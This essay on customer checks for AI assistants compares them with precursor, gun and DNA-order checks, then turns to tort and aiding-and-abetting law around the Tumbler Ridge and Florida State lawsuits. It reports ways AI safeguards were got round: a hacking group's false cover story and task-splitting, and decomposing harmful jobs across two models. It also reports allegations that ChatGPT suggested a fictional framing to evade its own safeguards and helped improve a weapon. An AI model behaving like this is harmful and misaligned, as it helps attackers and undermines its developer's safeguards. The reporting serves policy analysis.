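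The crackdown was sudden, so the changes in the first few months are hard to attribute to anything else. The recovery is harder to interpret, because the study had no similar market without a crackdown for comparison and can't show how much methamphetamine use would otherwise have grown over those 18 months. The study also doesn't measure the effect of asking customers for identification, which is a much smaller disruption than closing two huge suppliers. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the effect to a "highly concentrated" supply of ingredients, in a passage quoted in *It's hard to change a market* on Adam Shostack's blog, and warn that the result may be difficult to repeat for other drugs.

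A later study, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013), examined state restrictions on sales of cold medicines, which are closer to an ordinary customer check. States adopted the restrictions at different times, so the study could compare states that already had them with states that did not. The restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by an estimated 36 per cent, but the study found no evidence that people used less of the drug.

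These results could be explained by small local laboratories closing and larger producers elsewhere making up the difference. That would still benefit neighbours who no longer lived beside a toxic laboratory, but it would not help many drug users. The comparison can't track drugs between states, so it can't prove this explanation. The count of laboratories also depends on how many the police discovered.

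Precursor rules had less encouraging results in the Czech Republic, where small producers supplied most of the methamphetamine market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* looked for sudden changes in Czech figures around the time of new rules. It found that the rules did not necessarily reduce the market or the number of non-fatal poisonings, while organised crime and foreign suppliers became more involved. Because the study followed one country over time, something other than the rules may have drawn those groups in.

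Evidence about the explosives rules is thinner. EU governments must tell the Commission each year how many suspicious transactions, thefts and licence applications they recorded. Those numbers indicate whether sellers are using the system, but not how many bombings it prevented, partly because attacks are rare and partly because nobody can count the people who gave up on a purchase when a shop asked for identification.

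### Evidence from gun sales

The effects of gun rules are easier to measure, since American states have changed their rules at different times and record every death. Ludwig and Cook (2000) examined the Brady Act, which introduced federal background checks in 1994. Thirty-two states had to tighten their procedures, and the other 18 already had similar rules. Homicide did not fall significantly more in the 32 states, but gun suicides among people aged 55 and over fell more there. The comparison could miss a benefit if the Act also reduced the flow of guns into the other 18. The study also did not measure the effect of checks on private sales, which the Act did not require.

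Some states go further and require a permit to buy a handgun. Applicants usually have to deal directly with the police or another public agency, and may have to give fingerprints or take a safety course. Connecticut introduced such a law in 1995, and Missouri repealed its own in 2007. Webster, Crifasi and Vernick (2014) found that, after allowing for other factors, Missouri's gun homicide rate rose by about 1.1 deaths per 100,000 people a year, or 23 per cent, after the repeal. Homicides without guns did not change in the same way, which makes a general rise in violence a less likely explanation.

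Rudolph and colleagues (2015) compared Connecticut with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other states that had matched Connecticut's record before the law. Over the next ten years, Connecticut had about 40 per cent fewer gun homicides than the synthetic control. McCourt and colleagues (2020) added more years of data to both analyses and estimated a 28 per cent fall in Connecticut and a 47 per cent rise in Missouri. They found no comparable benefit in Maryland or Pennsylvania, which had extended checks to private handgun sales without requiring a permit of this kind.

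These percentages don't reliably predict what a permit law would do elsewhere. Each estimate comes from one state, and the comparison can't separate the law's effect from that of everything else that changed there at the same time. Missouri widened its right of self-defence in the same year it dropped permits. The first synthetic Connecticut consisted mostly of Rhode Island, so an unusual decade in that small state could distort the result. Homicide moved in opposite directions when one state added a permit and another removed it, which makes coincidence less likely, but two states are still very few.

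These studies also can't show which part of a permit law matters. A trip to the police station might discourage straw buyers, the wait might give angry people time to calm down, or fingerprints might reveal false identities. A government that copied only the paperwork could miss the benefit.

The 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, RAND's review of gun policy research, finds moderate evidence that background checks by dealers reduce gun homicides. Moderate is the second-highest of four grades and requires at least two sound studies that find an effect in the same direction, with no equally good study contradicting them. RAND rates the evidence on checks for private sales as inconclusive.

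One reason may be that some sellers ignore the law. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2018) looked at three states that had recently extended background checks to private sales. If people were obeying, the total number of checks should have gone up. It did in Delaware, but there was no clear increase in Colorado or Washington. A study of deaths in those two states might therefore find no benefit even if checks work well when private sellers carry them out.

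## Customer checks for AI assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI already check some of their customers. Their ordinary models refuse much of the riskiest work in computer security and biology, but people who prove who they are can get a more permissive version. The companies adopted these checks themselves, and no American statute appears to require them.

### What a check would involve

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes customer checks for AI tools used in biology, modeled on anti-money-laundering rules. A bank verifies a customer's identity when she opens an account, then monitors the account for suspicious payments. Under the proposal, a developer would verify a researcher's identity and institution, screen the model's output, and look for suspicious patterns in her use over time. The developer could rely partly on universities and companies, which already vet researchers when they hire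 them and review their experiments. An identity check alone would miss a researcher who gradually turned to misuse, while monitoring alone might detect the misuse without revealing who was responsible.

A check could also require the developer to ask users what their work is for and to report suspicious users to an authority. American law already makes online services report child sexual abuse material they know about, but there seems to be no general duty to report a user who may be planning a cyberattack. A broad duty might produce more reports than anyone could read. American financial institutions already file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year.

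Most requests should need no customer checks. The padlock question, textbook biology and ordinary programming should stay open to anyone. Someone who wants a working attack on a software flaw, to prove that the flaw is serious, might have to show identification and explain the purpose. A person who tests companies' defences by breaking into their systems should also show that she works for a real testing firm and that the owner of each system has agreed. For work on making a virus more dangerous, the developer should ask for evidence of the laboratory's biosafety approval and watch the account closely. Developers should report a customer to the authorities only if there are signs of a plan to hurt someone, because reporting based on subject alone would include every virologist.

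A chemical supplier can look up a substance on a list to see which rules apply, but an AI developer has to use a classifier, which is software that estimates whether a request is risky. Classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests and miss risky ones.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

OpenAI has moved from restricting what its models do towards verifying who uses their most sensitive abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In April, it planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, explains that the company's ordinary models block most security work because the field is inherently dual-use.

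Some people who work on software don't need to apply for verification. Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, lists reviewing code, fixing known flaws and sorting security alerts as work that ordinary models will do.

| Scheme | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Photo identification or business registration, the applicant's work, account security | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real |
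| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Also background checks on staff and evidence of a genuine testing team | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools, for up to 75 people |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government | The riskiest authorised tests, for up to 25 people |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Identity, intended use and risk; individuals also need a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some models |
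| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Identity, intended use, risk and security skills | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and special security models |
| OpenAI: biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, and a purpose that fits the institution's mission | Approved biology research on its main models |

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's check on individuals includes government identification. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Anthropic's check on testing firms relies heavily on other organisations' judgement. A firm can qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work.

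Approval doesn't remove every restriction. In all three tiers, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, the mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also keeps approved users' conversations to check for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. OpenAI lets approved users work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and bars them from passing their access on to customers.

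Applicants refused by either company can keep using its ordinary models. Anthropic lets them try again after seven days. If an applicant qualifies only for a lower tier, Anthropic grants access to that tier while it reviews the rest of the application. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt after a failed identity check. It tells individual applicants that if their account remains ineligible, support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

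The biology terms put more responsibility on the customer's institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to confirm that they have a named person who watches for misuse by insiders. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party wins damages because somebody used the access in breach of the terms. That gives a university a good reason to supervise its staff, although it promises to cover OpenAI's costs, not to compensate the injured person.

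Checks like these can restore help that researchers would otherwise lose. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2, which is open only to vetted customers, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In August, before Anthropic opened its verification programme for life scientists, Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, and Anthropic told researchers to use its less capable Opus models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a separate scheme for selected institutions, says the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some scientists. There seems to be no public evidence yet of how many attackers the checks have kept out.

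### Checks on cloud customers

Governments first considered checking the customers of cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that these companies identify anyone who buys enough computing power to train one of the most capable models. Nearly all customers buy less than that and would not be checked.

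In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule, based on an order that President Trump had signed in 2021. It would have required cloud companies to find out which customers were foreign, verify who they were, and record details such as their addresses and means of payment. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. This reporting duty came from an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025. The department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required checks on customers who bought enough computing power to train a very large model, but the governor vetoed it.

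These proposals were mainly about people who train models. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so California's check would not have covered someone who rented a server to get hacking advice from a freely available model. The federal proposal would have required identification only if that customer was foreign.

### The limits of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried to decide directly who could use a model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes an order that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent to Anthropic on 12 June, three days after the company launched Fable 5. Lutnick told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The government and Anthropic disagreed about a possible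 jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards.

The government based the order on export control, citing concerns about "emerging and foundational technologies", a category in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which probably explains why the order covered Anthropic's staff. It is less clear that a foreigner who only receives a model's answers has received controlled technology, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

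Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because cutting off only foreign users, as the order required, would have been difficult. Assistants usually have no information about their users' nationality. Nationality is also a poor guide to who intends harm. As written, the order would have cut off a Canadian hospital trying to protect its network but not an American criminal.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. Mythos 5 came back first, for a limited group, after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic promised to start restoring access the next day (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs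 on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*), and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Axios describes this as a request and mentions no legal order. OpenAI now lists a version of GPT-5.6 among its older models, which people can use without special approval.

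An executive order from early June will probably have a longer effect. It asks developers to show some models to the government before any other outside partner. The arrangement is voluntary, but the threshold for which models qualify is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators published powers to request information and evaluate models. Investors and executives told Axios they would accept rules but not case-by-case decisions. Their complaint seems reasonable, since a company can't design a customer check around criteria it isn't allowed to see.

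### How far the comparison with chemicals goes

Customer checks are a weak way to control facts and explanations, because any approved user can copy an answer onto a public forum where users aren't checked. Instructions need to leak only once, whereas a bomb maker who runs out of bleach has to buy more. Checks should work better for ongoing work, such as spending days looking for flaws in a company's software or helping a beginner understand why each experiment failed, because the developer can end that help by closing the account.

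Criminals can also disguise their purpose. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets. The hackers told the model they were testing defences for a cybersecurity firm, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. A check on institutions would have required evidence for that story. An intelligence service could set up a real company to provide it, but an ordinary criminal would find that much harder.

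Customers can also divide a harmful task among several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had a weak, freely available model split malicious programming jobs into innocent-looking parts, then gave the difficult parts to Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time. The two models produced deliberately insecure code in 43 per cent of attempts, while neither succeeded more than 3 per cent of the time alone. The stronger model's developer would have seen nothing suspicious, even if it had known who the customer was.

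Open-weight models are a more basic problem because anyone can download one and run it privately, without a provider to check who they are. Axios reports that two security evaluations found Chinese AI systems level with the best American models in cybersecurity. It also found that the use of Chinese open models had surged in the weeks before the article, partly because of cost. RUSI is more cautious and argues that open models have come much closer to closed ones, but that closed models are still better at the hardest kinds of attack.

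The leading models have also improved since then. In Anthropic's tests of how well a model rediscovers known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6 per cent, up from 78.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. If closed models stay even a few months ahead of open ones, checks give defenders time to fix their systems before attackers get the same help. Checks on abilities that open models already have would mostly inconvenience honest customers.

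A developer can get much more evidence of a customer's intentions than a shopkeeper, who sees the customer for a few minutes and may have to judge from nervousness. An assistant receives the user's drafts, mistakes and follow-up questions. Someone who claims to be testing her own company's network may reveal that it belongs to somebody else. An approved researcher may start asking how to avoid the police, which is better evidence of intent than an order form. Monitoring is therefore probably more useful for assistants than for chemical sales, and proof of identity somewhat less useful.

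### Synthetic DNA

DNA suppliers have tried to check both the customer and the order. When a laboratory orders DNA, a careful supplier uses software to compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins before making it. If there is a match, staff ask what the DNA is for and whether the customer works somewhere that could handle it safely. A customer who orders a harmless sequence gets a much lighter check. This is a good model for assistants because how much customers have to prove depends on what they request.

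The American rules are mostly voluntary. In a 2024 framework, the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) tested the screening with the FBI's approval. Using a false name, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies on behalf of an organisation that does no laboratory work. They hid some of the fragments in harmless DNA. Thirty-six companies filled the order. Both checks failed, since the companies should have questioned a customer that does no laboratory work even if their software missed the virus.

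AI can make the order harder to recognise. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI protein-design tools to rewrite toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar, and some screening software missed many of them. After its makers improved it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. A developer that screens requests in ordinary language has a harder job, because it has no database of dangerous sentences comparable to those for dangerous sequences.

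DNA screening can also partly make up for the weakness of checks on assistants. Someone who gets instructions from an open-weight model may still need to buy DNA, and the supplier can refuse to sell it. Hacking has no equivalent step, because an attacker with working software and an internet connection may not need to buy anything else.

### Privacy and exclusion

An identity check links a user's name to conversations that may reveal more than a medical record. It also creates a store of documents worth stealing. In 2025, hackers who broke into a contractor for the chat service Discord may have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to prove their age.

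Customer checks do less damage if developers check only people who want specialised help and keep less information. Mythos models require 30 days of data retention by default, but Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store their conversations on their own systems, where software would still look for misuse. This would not help an individual researcher. A professional body might help her by confirming to the developer that she qualifies, without revealing her name unless a court orders it. The developer would never hold her passport, though she would have to trust the professional body instead, and investigators could still identify her if she did something wrong.

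Exclusion is harder to avoid. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers at either company, however skilled they are. OpenAI does not offer its security scheme in every region, and individuals need a paid plan as well as the security key. RUSI asks who sets the tiers, what the published criteria are, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. Anthropic's detailed list of acceptable evidence partly answers the question about criteria. The earlier proposal for neutral access would go further by requiring a developer to include everyone with a comparable legitimate need.

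Neither company offers much recourse. OpenAI has admitted that a technical error in its verification process caused some people to lose access. It apologised and told them to apply again, but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back. By contrast, an American who fails the background check for a gun can ask the government for the reason and challenge a mistaken record. Developers have some excuse for saying less, because a full explanation could teach an attacker how to pass next time. But an independent reviewer could see the reasons in confidence and correct mistakes.

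Outside reviewers would also make it harder for a company to use safety as a pretext for turning away a critic or a competitor. But if one government does the reviewing, foreign customers depend on its officials. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government, including any from a European grid operator that wants the strongest help to test its own defences. After the events of June, the operator might reasonably want its own regulator to have a say.

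## Whether a developer owes a duty to people its users harm

When a customer who passed every check hurts somebody, the injured person has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. Courts in common law countries start from the rule that nobody has to control another person or warn of another person's crime. Someone who overhears a stranger planning a robbery and tells no one is not liable to the victim, even if one phone call would have prevented the crime.

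A plaintiff can get around this rule in two main ways. The first is to show that the defendant had a special relationship with either the victim or the dangerous person. For example, a school must take care to protect its pupils, and a prison must take care to control its inmates. The second is to show that the defendant's own conduct created the risk, in which case the ordinary duty of care applies without any special relationship.

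Words can create such a risk. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced each other to reach him and forced another car onto the central divider, killing its driver, Ronald Weirum. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its own broadcasts had encouraged the race. The court also rejected the station's First Amendment defense.

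A family that says a developer should have called the police is complaining about a failure to act, so it will usually need to show a special relationship. If the family says the assistant helped plan the attack, it can argue that the company created the risk. Some current lawsuits make both claims, and a court could accept one and reject the other.

Judges can also refuse to recognise a duty for reasons of policy. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a worker allegedly caught COVID-19 through his employer's carelessness and infected his wife, who became severely ill. The California Supreme Court accepted that this was foreseeable but found no duty to employees' households, partly because there could be so many claims. A developer with hundreds of millions of users will probably make the same argument.

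### *Tarasoff* and its limits

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, but they let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was in Brazil, and Poddar killed her after she came home.

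The California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court based this duty on the therapist's role in caring for the patient, and compared the therapist to a doctor who has to warn a family about a patient's infectious disease. Psychiatrists objected that they can't reliably predict violence, but the court required only that they use the skill of their profession.

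In the same judgment, the court found that the campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff. They had known about the threat and had briefly held Poddar, but the court found that they had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff. This part of the ruling helps AI developers a good deal, since it means knowing about a threat doesn't create a duty by itself.

California later narrowed the therapist's duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened any identifiable child. A California statute now makes therapists liable for failing to protect others only if a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Texas has refused to adopt the duty, while Washington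 has extended it to foreseeable victims whom the patient never named.

California has also been reluctant to apply therapists' duties to other people who give emotional support. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. That case concerned self-harm, but a developer could cite it to argue that intimate conversation isn't enough to make its assistant a therapist.

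In his *Tarasoff* dissent, Justice William Clark feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists, go untreated and become more dangerous. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared homicide rates across states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised them by about 5 per cent. That estimate seems too large to accept without question, because patients in therapy probably commit only a small share of homicides. But Clark's concern applies to assistants too, since a user who fears a police visit can easily switch to a model that nobody monitors.

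### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most important test of these rules for AI concerns Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI accepts the basic facts about its part. In June 2025 its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then considered whether to ban the account and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

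On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

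It is less clear what happened inside the company. Christian (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that employees urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police and that the leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter confirms that reviewers considered a referral but doesn't mention anyone recommending one.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack to be reported. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would refer the banned account to the police. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Neither statement proves that OpenAI broke a legal duty. American federal courts don't let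 claimants prove negligence with safety measures a company adopted after an injury, and Altman could sincerely regret a decision the law allowed.

### The lawsuits and OpenAI's defence

Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). The survivors claim that OpenAI executives put the company's image ahead of safety (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

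The province filed its own suit on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

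Other allegations concern what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar. The Canadian Press describes two articles in the magazine Mother Jones. One reports that ChatGPT suggested getting round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The other, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that ChatGPT called an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer "super cute" and later advised her how to make it work better. No court has yet made findings about these conversations.

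OpenAI fought to keep the chat logs secret. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court in northern California, ordered their release with narrow redactions. Conversations about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. Her order was about public access to the evidence, so it doesn't show how she will rule on duty.

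OpenAI has two main defences. In September it filed dozens of motions arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, because they involve the province's police, schools, firearms rules and mental health services (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also denies that it owed anyone a duty to call the police, in a motion whose unredacted version became public on 7 December. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, OpenAI argues that a chatbot maker doesn't have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn.

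OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs allege that an update in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version, said she would switch to another AI tool, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 per cent.

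These figures are evidence about whether OpenAI took reasonable care, which matters only if it had a duty. They could also help the plaintiffs, because a user who triggers 1,800 refusals has given the company many signs of trouble. They don't measure how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered.

Comparing OpenAI to a therapist may help the plaintiffs less than they hope. Under the California statute, a therapist would be liable only if Van Rootselaar had threatened victims the therapist could reasonably identify. If she described violence in general terms, the *Tarasoff* duty may not have covered the students she shot. This could change if the full logs show, for example, that she named the school.

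British Columbia's law could matter even if the cases stay in California, because an American judge can apply the law of the place where an injury happened. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) that the hosts of a private party generally owe no duty to people whom a drunk guest injures on the road. But bars can owe road users a duty, because they profit from selling alcohol and can watch how much a customer drinks. OpenAI resembles a bar in both respects, although a bar can see that its customer is about to drive.

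OpenAI would rely on *Rankin's Garage v. J.J.* (2018). Two teenagers took an unlocked car from a garage and crashed it, badly injuring one of them. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the garage owed the injured teenager no duty because the evidence didn't show that it should have foreseen a thief driving dangerously. OpenAI's reviewers had considered the possibility of real violence, so the company is in a weaker position than the garage.

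### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. As in the Canadian cases, OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn. It also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

That argument may work less well in Florida than elsewhere. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the state's Supreme Court held that people owe a duty of care if their conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. To establish that duty, the claimant doesn't have to show that the defendant could foresee exactly how the injury would happen. A jury could still decide later that this particular crime was too surprising for OpenAI to be responsible.

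Courts have been much stricter about foreseeability when the alleged risk comes from speech. In *Zamora v. CBS* (1979), a federal judge in Florida dismissed a claim that television violence had led a 15-year-old to kill his neighbour. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the Sixth Circuit found that the makers of violent games and a film owed no duty to the families of three pupils shot by a classmate in Kentucky. It thought the shooter's reaction to the games and film was too unusual for the companies to foresee.

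Those companies published the same material for everyone and had never heard from the killers, whereas a developer has the killer's questions on its servers and has answered them individually. That is a good reason to treat foreseeability differently, especially when the questions reveal a plan. But if no employee had read the Florida gunman's conversations and each question looked innocent, OpenAI knew little more about him than the game makers knew about the Kentucky pupil.

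OpenAI also invokes the First Amendment. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack answers that free speech can't shield the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her argument is strongest where she faults OpenAI for failing to act, because deciding not to call the police isn't speech. It is weaker if her claim depends on what ChatGPT told the gunman. In *Rice v. Paladin*, the case about the murder manual, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals, which OpenAI has not done.

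A lawsuit over a murder-suicide may also help define what a developer must foresee. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions, and both estates are suing OpenAI. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case while the other case went ahead in state court. According to Daily Journal, he explained that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. This matters to third parties because a developer might know that some users were becoming suicidal without having reason to think they were a danger to anyone else. Seeborg didn't decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to Soelberg or his mother.

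As of early December, no court appears to have ruled, in these cases or any other, on whether a developer owes a duty to people its users attack.

### Three Supreme Court cases on helping wrongdoers

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. Recent Supreme Court rulings make that kind of claim difficult, even if the company knew people were misusing its service.

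*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism law, alleging that the companies knew the group was using their services to recruit and raise money but did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies, holding that they would be liable only if they had consciously and culpably participated in the attack so as to help it succeed. The companies had supplied the same services to everyone, and their recommendation software treated terrorist material like any other content. Justice Clarence Thomas compared them to telephone and email companies, and observed that the family had identified no duty to cut off customers who used a service for crime.

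In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers whose guns reached drug cartels. The Court accepted that the makers may have known some dealers were breaking the law. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the makers had helped with, and failing to police the dealers better was not enough for aiding and abetting, which normally requires some positive act by a company that wants the crime to succeed.

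The ruling distinguished *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, when an ordinary doctor needed a few hundred a year. The company had encouraged these sales with bulk discounts, so a jury could conclude that it shared in his illegal business.

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) went further in protecting general services. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, many thousands of notices about subscribers who were illegally sharing music, and Cox had continued to serve many of those subscribers. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion in 2019. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A claimant must show that the provider encouraged infringement or that the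 service was tailored to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but thought the majority had restricted secondary liability more than necessary.

These cases concern companies accused of knowingly taking part in someone else's wrong, which a negligence claimant doesn't have to prove, so they don't decide whether a developer could be liable in negligence. *Cox* also applies only to copyright, although courts may borrow its reasoning. The rulings therefore threaten the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' aiding and abetting claims much more than their negligence claims.

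### Whether a tailored answer is active help

The companies in *Taamneh* passed on other people's content, whereas an assistant writes something new for each user. It may ask about the user's aims, correct mistakes and suggest a next step. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband and get away with it. If a person had written that plan, knowing what it was for, few courts would hesitate to call it active help.

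In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court treated *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) as the leading case on aiding and abetting. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, and did the typing and bookkeeping for his sales of stolen goods. She was not present when Welch killed a man during a burglary, but the D.C. Circuit held her liable for the death because she had helped the enterprise for years and must have known it was criminal. She had done only ordinary office work, of a kind that AI assistants now do for millions of people.

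Developers can reply that giving each user an individual answer is part of the general service, much as a telephone company connects each caller to a different number, and that they don't favour criminals. Nobody at the company chose to help the woman in North Carolina, and perhaps nobody there knew that she existed. Hamilton was liable because of what she knew as well as what she did. A developer doesn't obviously have the same guilty knowledge just because its software processed the words "murder my husband".

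The developer has the stronger argument on aiding and abetting, at least until an employee learns what is happening. If a reviewer read the murder plan and the company let the conversation continue, the company's position would be much closer to Hamilton's. OpenAI instead banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and nothing public suggests that its reviewers knew about the second account before the attack.

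Tailoring helps claimants more in negligence, because it makes it easier to argue that the company created the risk. Improving a device for a would-be killer increases the danger to other people even if no employee knows about it. The radio station in *Weirum* owed a duty even though it didn't know the two teenagers. A general explanation of how a padlock works adds much less to the danger, since a burglar could get the same information from a manual.

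### How the five models answer the question

A developer regulated as a common carrier would owe the least to strangers. Carriers have a special relationship with their passengers, but not with people whom a passenger attacks after getting off the train. A telephone company has no duty to listen for murder plots. If OpenAI were a carrier, its failure to report Van Rootselaar would probably have been lawful, and the plaintiffs would also have trouble suing over ChatGPT's answers.

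American online platforms are in nearly the same position. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man used a discussion website to find a drug dealer and died from heroin that contained fentanyl. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the site. It also found that the site owed him no duty of care, because its recommendations and notifications worked the same way for every topic and so had not created the risk. A developer whose model improved a weapon could not easily argue that its role was neutral.

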